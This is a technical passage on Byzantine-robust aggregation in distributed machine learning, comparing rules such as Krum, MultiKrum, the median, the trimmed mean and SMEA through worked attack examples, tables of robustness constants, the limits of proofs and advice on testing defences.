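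Optimised attacks avoid this explosion by choosing the most damaging vector in each round separately, but the resulting attack may not be the worst over a whole run. An invented example with one parameter shows why. The model starts at the good minimum, $w=0$, where the loss is 0. The loss rises steeply to the left, as $4w^2$, and gently to the right, as $w^2$, up to a ridge at $w=2$. Beyond the ridge, it falls to a second minimum where the loss is 3. The learning rate is 0.1, and the attackers can shift $w$ by 0.5 per round in either direction.

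An attacker who maximises the loss after each round pushes left, because a first push to the left raises the loss to 1, compared with 0.25 for a push to the right. The honest gradients push back, and $w$ settles at about −0.63 with a loss of 1.6. When the attack stops, the model returns to the good minimum. An attack that searches only one round ahead would never find the lasting damage that comes from pushing right. Pushing right does less harm at first, but it moves the model across the ridge in round 8. Honest training then carries the model to the bad minimum, where it stays after the attack ends.

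### The smallest valid constant for Krum and MultiKrum

Any number larger than a valid constant $\kappa$ for a rule is also valid, so comparing the published constants of two rules does not show which is more robust. Bareilles and colleagues therefore use the smallest valid constant, $\kappa^*$, which is the supremum of the ratio of squared error to variance. The ratio in any one example is a lower bound on $\kappa^*$, and any constant proved valid is an upper bound.

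Bareilles and colleagues' example for MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, could also serve as an attack. Suppose there are ten workers, two of them adversarial, and $m=8$. Two honest workers send −1 and six send 0, so the honest mean is −0.25. Both attackers send 0.99, nearly the mirror image of −1. In the version of the rule that the paper analyses, each score is based on the squared distances from an update to its eight nearest neighbours, including itself. These distances sum to 6 for the workers that sent −1, about 5.9 for the attackers and about 2 for the rest. MultiKrum therefore drops the two honest workers that sent −1, keeps the attackers and returns about +0.25. The squared error is 1.32 times the honest variance, and it approaches 1.33 as the attackers move closer to 1.

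The table shows the formulas' values for 10 adversarial workers among 100. The bounds for Krum and MultiKrum are from Bareilles and colleagues, and the upper bounds for the other two rules are from *Fixing by Mixing*. The lower bound for the median uses Bareilles and colleagues' example for Krum, in which 51 workers send 0 and 49 send 1. Krum and the median both return 0, although the honest workers may include all 49 that sent 1.

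| Rule | Lower bound on κ* | Upper bound on κ* |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 (limit for any rule) | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Median | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The upper bound for the trimmed mean is below the lower bounds for the median and Krum. By this measure, the trimmed mean is more robust than either of them against every attack, including attacks nobody has invented. No experiment could have established this. The trimmed mean may still give a less accurate model in a particular test, and in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues the median did better on average.

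The bounds do not settle whether MultiKrum is more robust than Krum, since both constants could be 2. The upper bound for MultiKrum improves on Krum's only when $m$ is large enough, at least about 17% of the workers if very few are adversarial. *Fixing by Mixing* called the earlier analysis of Krum tight, but it proves tightness only in order of magnitude. Bareilles and colleagues call the analysis loose. They are right about the constant, but their own upper bound is only 3% lower (6.6 instead of 6.75) and still more than five times the lower bound. The exact constants for the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the median remain an open problem in general.

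### An attack constructed in a proof

Some proofs contain attacks that an experimenter would be unlikely to try. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) contains such an attack against the aggregation rule SMEA. SMEA compares all groups of $n-f$ updates, picks the group with the smallest variance in its most variable direction, and averages its updates.

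Suppose there are six workers, two of them adversarial, and the four honest gradients are −1, −1, 1 and 1 in every round. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. If both attackers send 2, the group {1, 1, 2, 2} has a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA selects it and returns its mean, 1.5, which is larger than any honest gradient. This construction requires at least a third of the workers to be adversarial. With fewer attackers, every group of $n-f$ workers must include honest gradients of both −1 and 1, and the attackers must send less extreme values to be selected.

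The attackers also watch the honest messages and react to a tiny change in the data. Suppose each honest worker has 100 training examples, and replacing one example lowers one honest gradient from 1 to 0.99. When the attackers see this, they send an enormous value instead of 2, so SMEA rejects them and averages the honest gradients. If the parameter starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, then after 100 rounds it is −15 with the original data and 0.025 with just one of the 400 examples replaced.

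This would be a strange way to sabotage training, because the attackers do no harm in the second run. Their aim is to make the model depend heavily on a single example. Learning theory measures this dependence as stability, the largest change in the loss on any input when one training example changes. A model's loss on new data is close to its loss on the training data if the model is stable, but may be much higher if it isn't.

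Workers that can only falsify their data cannot carry out this attack. In the example their gradients cannot exceed 1, and they have to choose their data before training starts, so they cannot react to messages. Boudou and colleagues prove that $f$ such workers add instability of the order of $f/(n-f)$ under SMEA with convex losses. If the workers can send anything and make up at least a third of the total, the order is at least $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. The paper also constructs data for which the gap between training loss and loss on new data is proportional to the instability. On these data, arbitrary messages make the gap larger than poisoned data can, by a factor of the order of

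$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}.$$

This expression is 2 when a third of the workers are adversarial and about 7 when 50 of 101 are. Farhadkhani and colleagues compared the two threats in 2024 and found no such difference, because they studied the training loss. An attack's effect on the training loss depends only on how far the aggregate is from the right direction in each round, and poisoned data can distort the aggregate's direction about as much as arbitrary messages can.

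Experiments had long shown that attacks on messages lower test accuracy more than flipped labels do. By the inequality at the start, this could not show that arbitrary messages are the greater threat, because flipping labels may be a weak way to poison data. The proof settles the question for SMEA when at least a third of the workers are adversarial. Boudou and colleagues also say the proof explains the earlier experiments, which is doubtful. One of the experiments they cite, in *Fixing by Mixing*, had 4 adversarial workers among 17, and for shares below a third they conjecture that the two threats differ only by a constant factor. In their simulation with 15 workers, the error was larger under arbitrary messages for every $f$ from 1 to 7. Some of the models in *Fixing by Mixing* also ended at about 10% accuracy on ten digits, no better than guessing. Those models had probably failed on the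 training data too, which a theory about error on new data does not explain.

The result suggests that limiting what adversarial workers can do would also improve the worst case. With a zero-knowledge proof, a worker can show that it computed its update correctly from data it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. Requiring this proof restricts attackers to poisoning their data, when they could otherwise send any update. Boudou and colleagues recommend such proofs where the computation is practical, together with a robust rule, since the data may still be false.

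### Limits of proofs

A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, but its guarantee may be too weak to be useful. The theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* on training with full-data gradients shows how $\kappa$ enters. As before, $Q$ is the average loss of the honest workers, and $\zeta^2$ limits how much their gradients differ. If the gradient of $Q$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then after $T$ rounds the server can output parameters $\hat w$ with

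$$\lVert\nabla Q(\hat w)\rVert^2\ \le\ 4\kappa\,\zeta^2+\frac{4L\,\big(Q(w_0)-Q_{\min}\big)}{T}.$$

The second term vanishes with longer training, but the first does not. For the median with 2 adversarial workers among 5, the published constant of 36 allows a final gradient of length up to $12\zeta$. The exact constant of 2 lowers this to $2.8\zeta$. Neither figure gives the model's accuracy. When workers use random batches and momentum, as in most experiments, the first term grows to $36\kappa\zeta^2$. The theorem then limits only the expected squared length of the gradient for a model that the server picks at random from all the rounds, whereas most operators would use the last model.

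Comparing rules by loose constants can rank them in the wrong order. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it, changes a rule's constant from $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. The table applies this formula to 4 adversarial workers among 17. The accuracies are from the paper's MNIST experiment with very unequal data (Dirichlet parameter α = 0.1), and each is the lowest of the peak accuracies under five attacks.

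| Rule | Bound on κ, alone | Bound on κ, with mixing | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.7 | 23.8 | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 11.9 | 27.5% | 79.0% |

Mixing improved every rule in the experiment, but the proved bounds are about three times worse with it, so an operator who chose by the bounds would leave it out. Mixing improves the bounds for Krum and the median only when fewer than about 10% of workers are adversarial, and it never improves the bound for the trimmed mean. The paper suggests that an average-case analysis might explain the measured benefit. The bounds with mixing are too loose to be very informative about the worst case. The measured accuracies don't show the worst case either, but they are direct evidence about the five attacks tested.

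A rule's constant can also change greatly while the rule stays the same. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, compared a rule's error with the largest distance between two honest updates. For the median, their constant grew with the number of workers or parameters. With 10 adversarial workers among 100 and a million parameters, it is 10.5. A year later, the analysis in *Fixing by Mixing* lowered it to 1.6. Boudou and colleagues also use the letter $\kappa$, but they divide by the variance in only the most variable direction, so their values are not comparable with those above.

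Real data may also violate a proof's assumptions. Farhadkhani and colleagues list several assumptions from earlier proofs that often fail in practice. Some proofs required gradient noise to have a fixed upper limit, which even normally distributed noise does not have, and others required the noise to vanish during training. Their own proof needs only unbiased gradients with limited variance and a smooth loss, but it assumes that all honest workers draw data from the same distribution.

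Proofs for heterogeneous data usually assume a fixed limit, such as $\zeta^2$, on how much honest workers' gradients differ. This assumption fails for very simple models. If two honest workers have the losses $w^2/2$ and $3w^2/2$, their gradients are $w$ and $3w$. Each differs from the mean by $w$, so the difference grows without limit as $w$ does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the usual assumption excludes even least-squares regression, and that the resulting lower bounds on the error are "essentially vacuous" and far from what experiments show. Under a more realistic assumption, they prove that training can break down even when fewer than half the workers are adversarial. A guarantee of safety up to one half may therefore be too strong for real data.

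### How experiments can give stronger evidence

An experiment cannot prove an upper limit on the damage, but it can provide evidence against the existence of a much worse attack. One way is to report how the lowest accuracy found changes as the search tries more attacks. If it is 85% after ten attacks, 80% after a hundred and 70% after a thousand, the search has probably not reached the worst case. If it stays at 79% from the hundredth attack to the ten-thousandth, a much lower accuracy is less likely.

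A search can also level off because it covers only one kind of attack. Take the honest values 0, 1 and 1 again, and suppose the two attackers use ALIE but only add the shift. As $z$ grows, the error of the median rises to 1/3 and stays there. The maximum error is 2/3, which the attackers reach by subtracting the shift. The search therefore needs to try several kinds of vectors and shifts in both directions. It should also include attackers that wait, react to messages or accept less damage at first.

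Testers can check a search method on a problem with a known answer. For the median, a program can compute the largest possible error in a round exactly, even for a large model. If a search finds an error only half that large, its failure to break a more complicated rule is weak evidence that the rule is robust. Examples from proofs can serve the same purpose. An attack that mirrors an honest minority should do well against MultiKrum, and a search that misses it needs improvement.

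Because the program knows which workers are honest, a simulation can also record the squared error of the aggregate divided by the honest variance in every round. Suppose that the largest ratio in a run with the trimmed mean is 0.3, with 10 adversarial workers among 100. The upper bound on this ratio is 0.84, so no attack on those honest updates could have raised the squared error in that round to more than 2.8 times the observed value. For Krum, with an upper bound of 6.6, the same observation would rule out only squared errors more than 22 times as large. These bounds limit the error in one round, not the final damage, but they show how much the search may have missed.

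Designers who tune a defence until it withstands their own attack suite have fitted it to those attacks, so a fairer test is to give the finished code to outsiders who have a reason to break it. The published claim should then state the numbers of workers, the kinds of attack and the amount of search. It should say, for example, "no attack we tried brought accuracy below 79%" rather than "the scheme is robust", which a stronger attack could later disprove.
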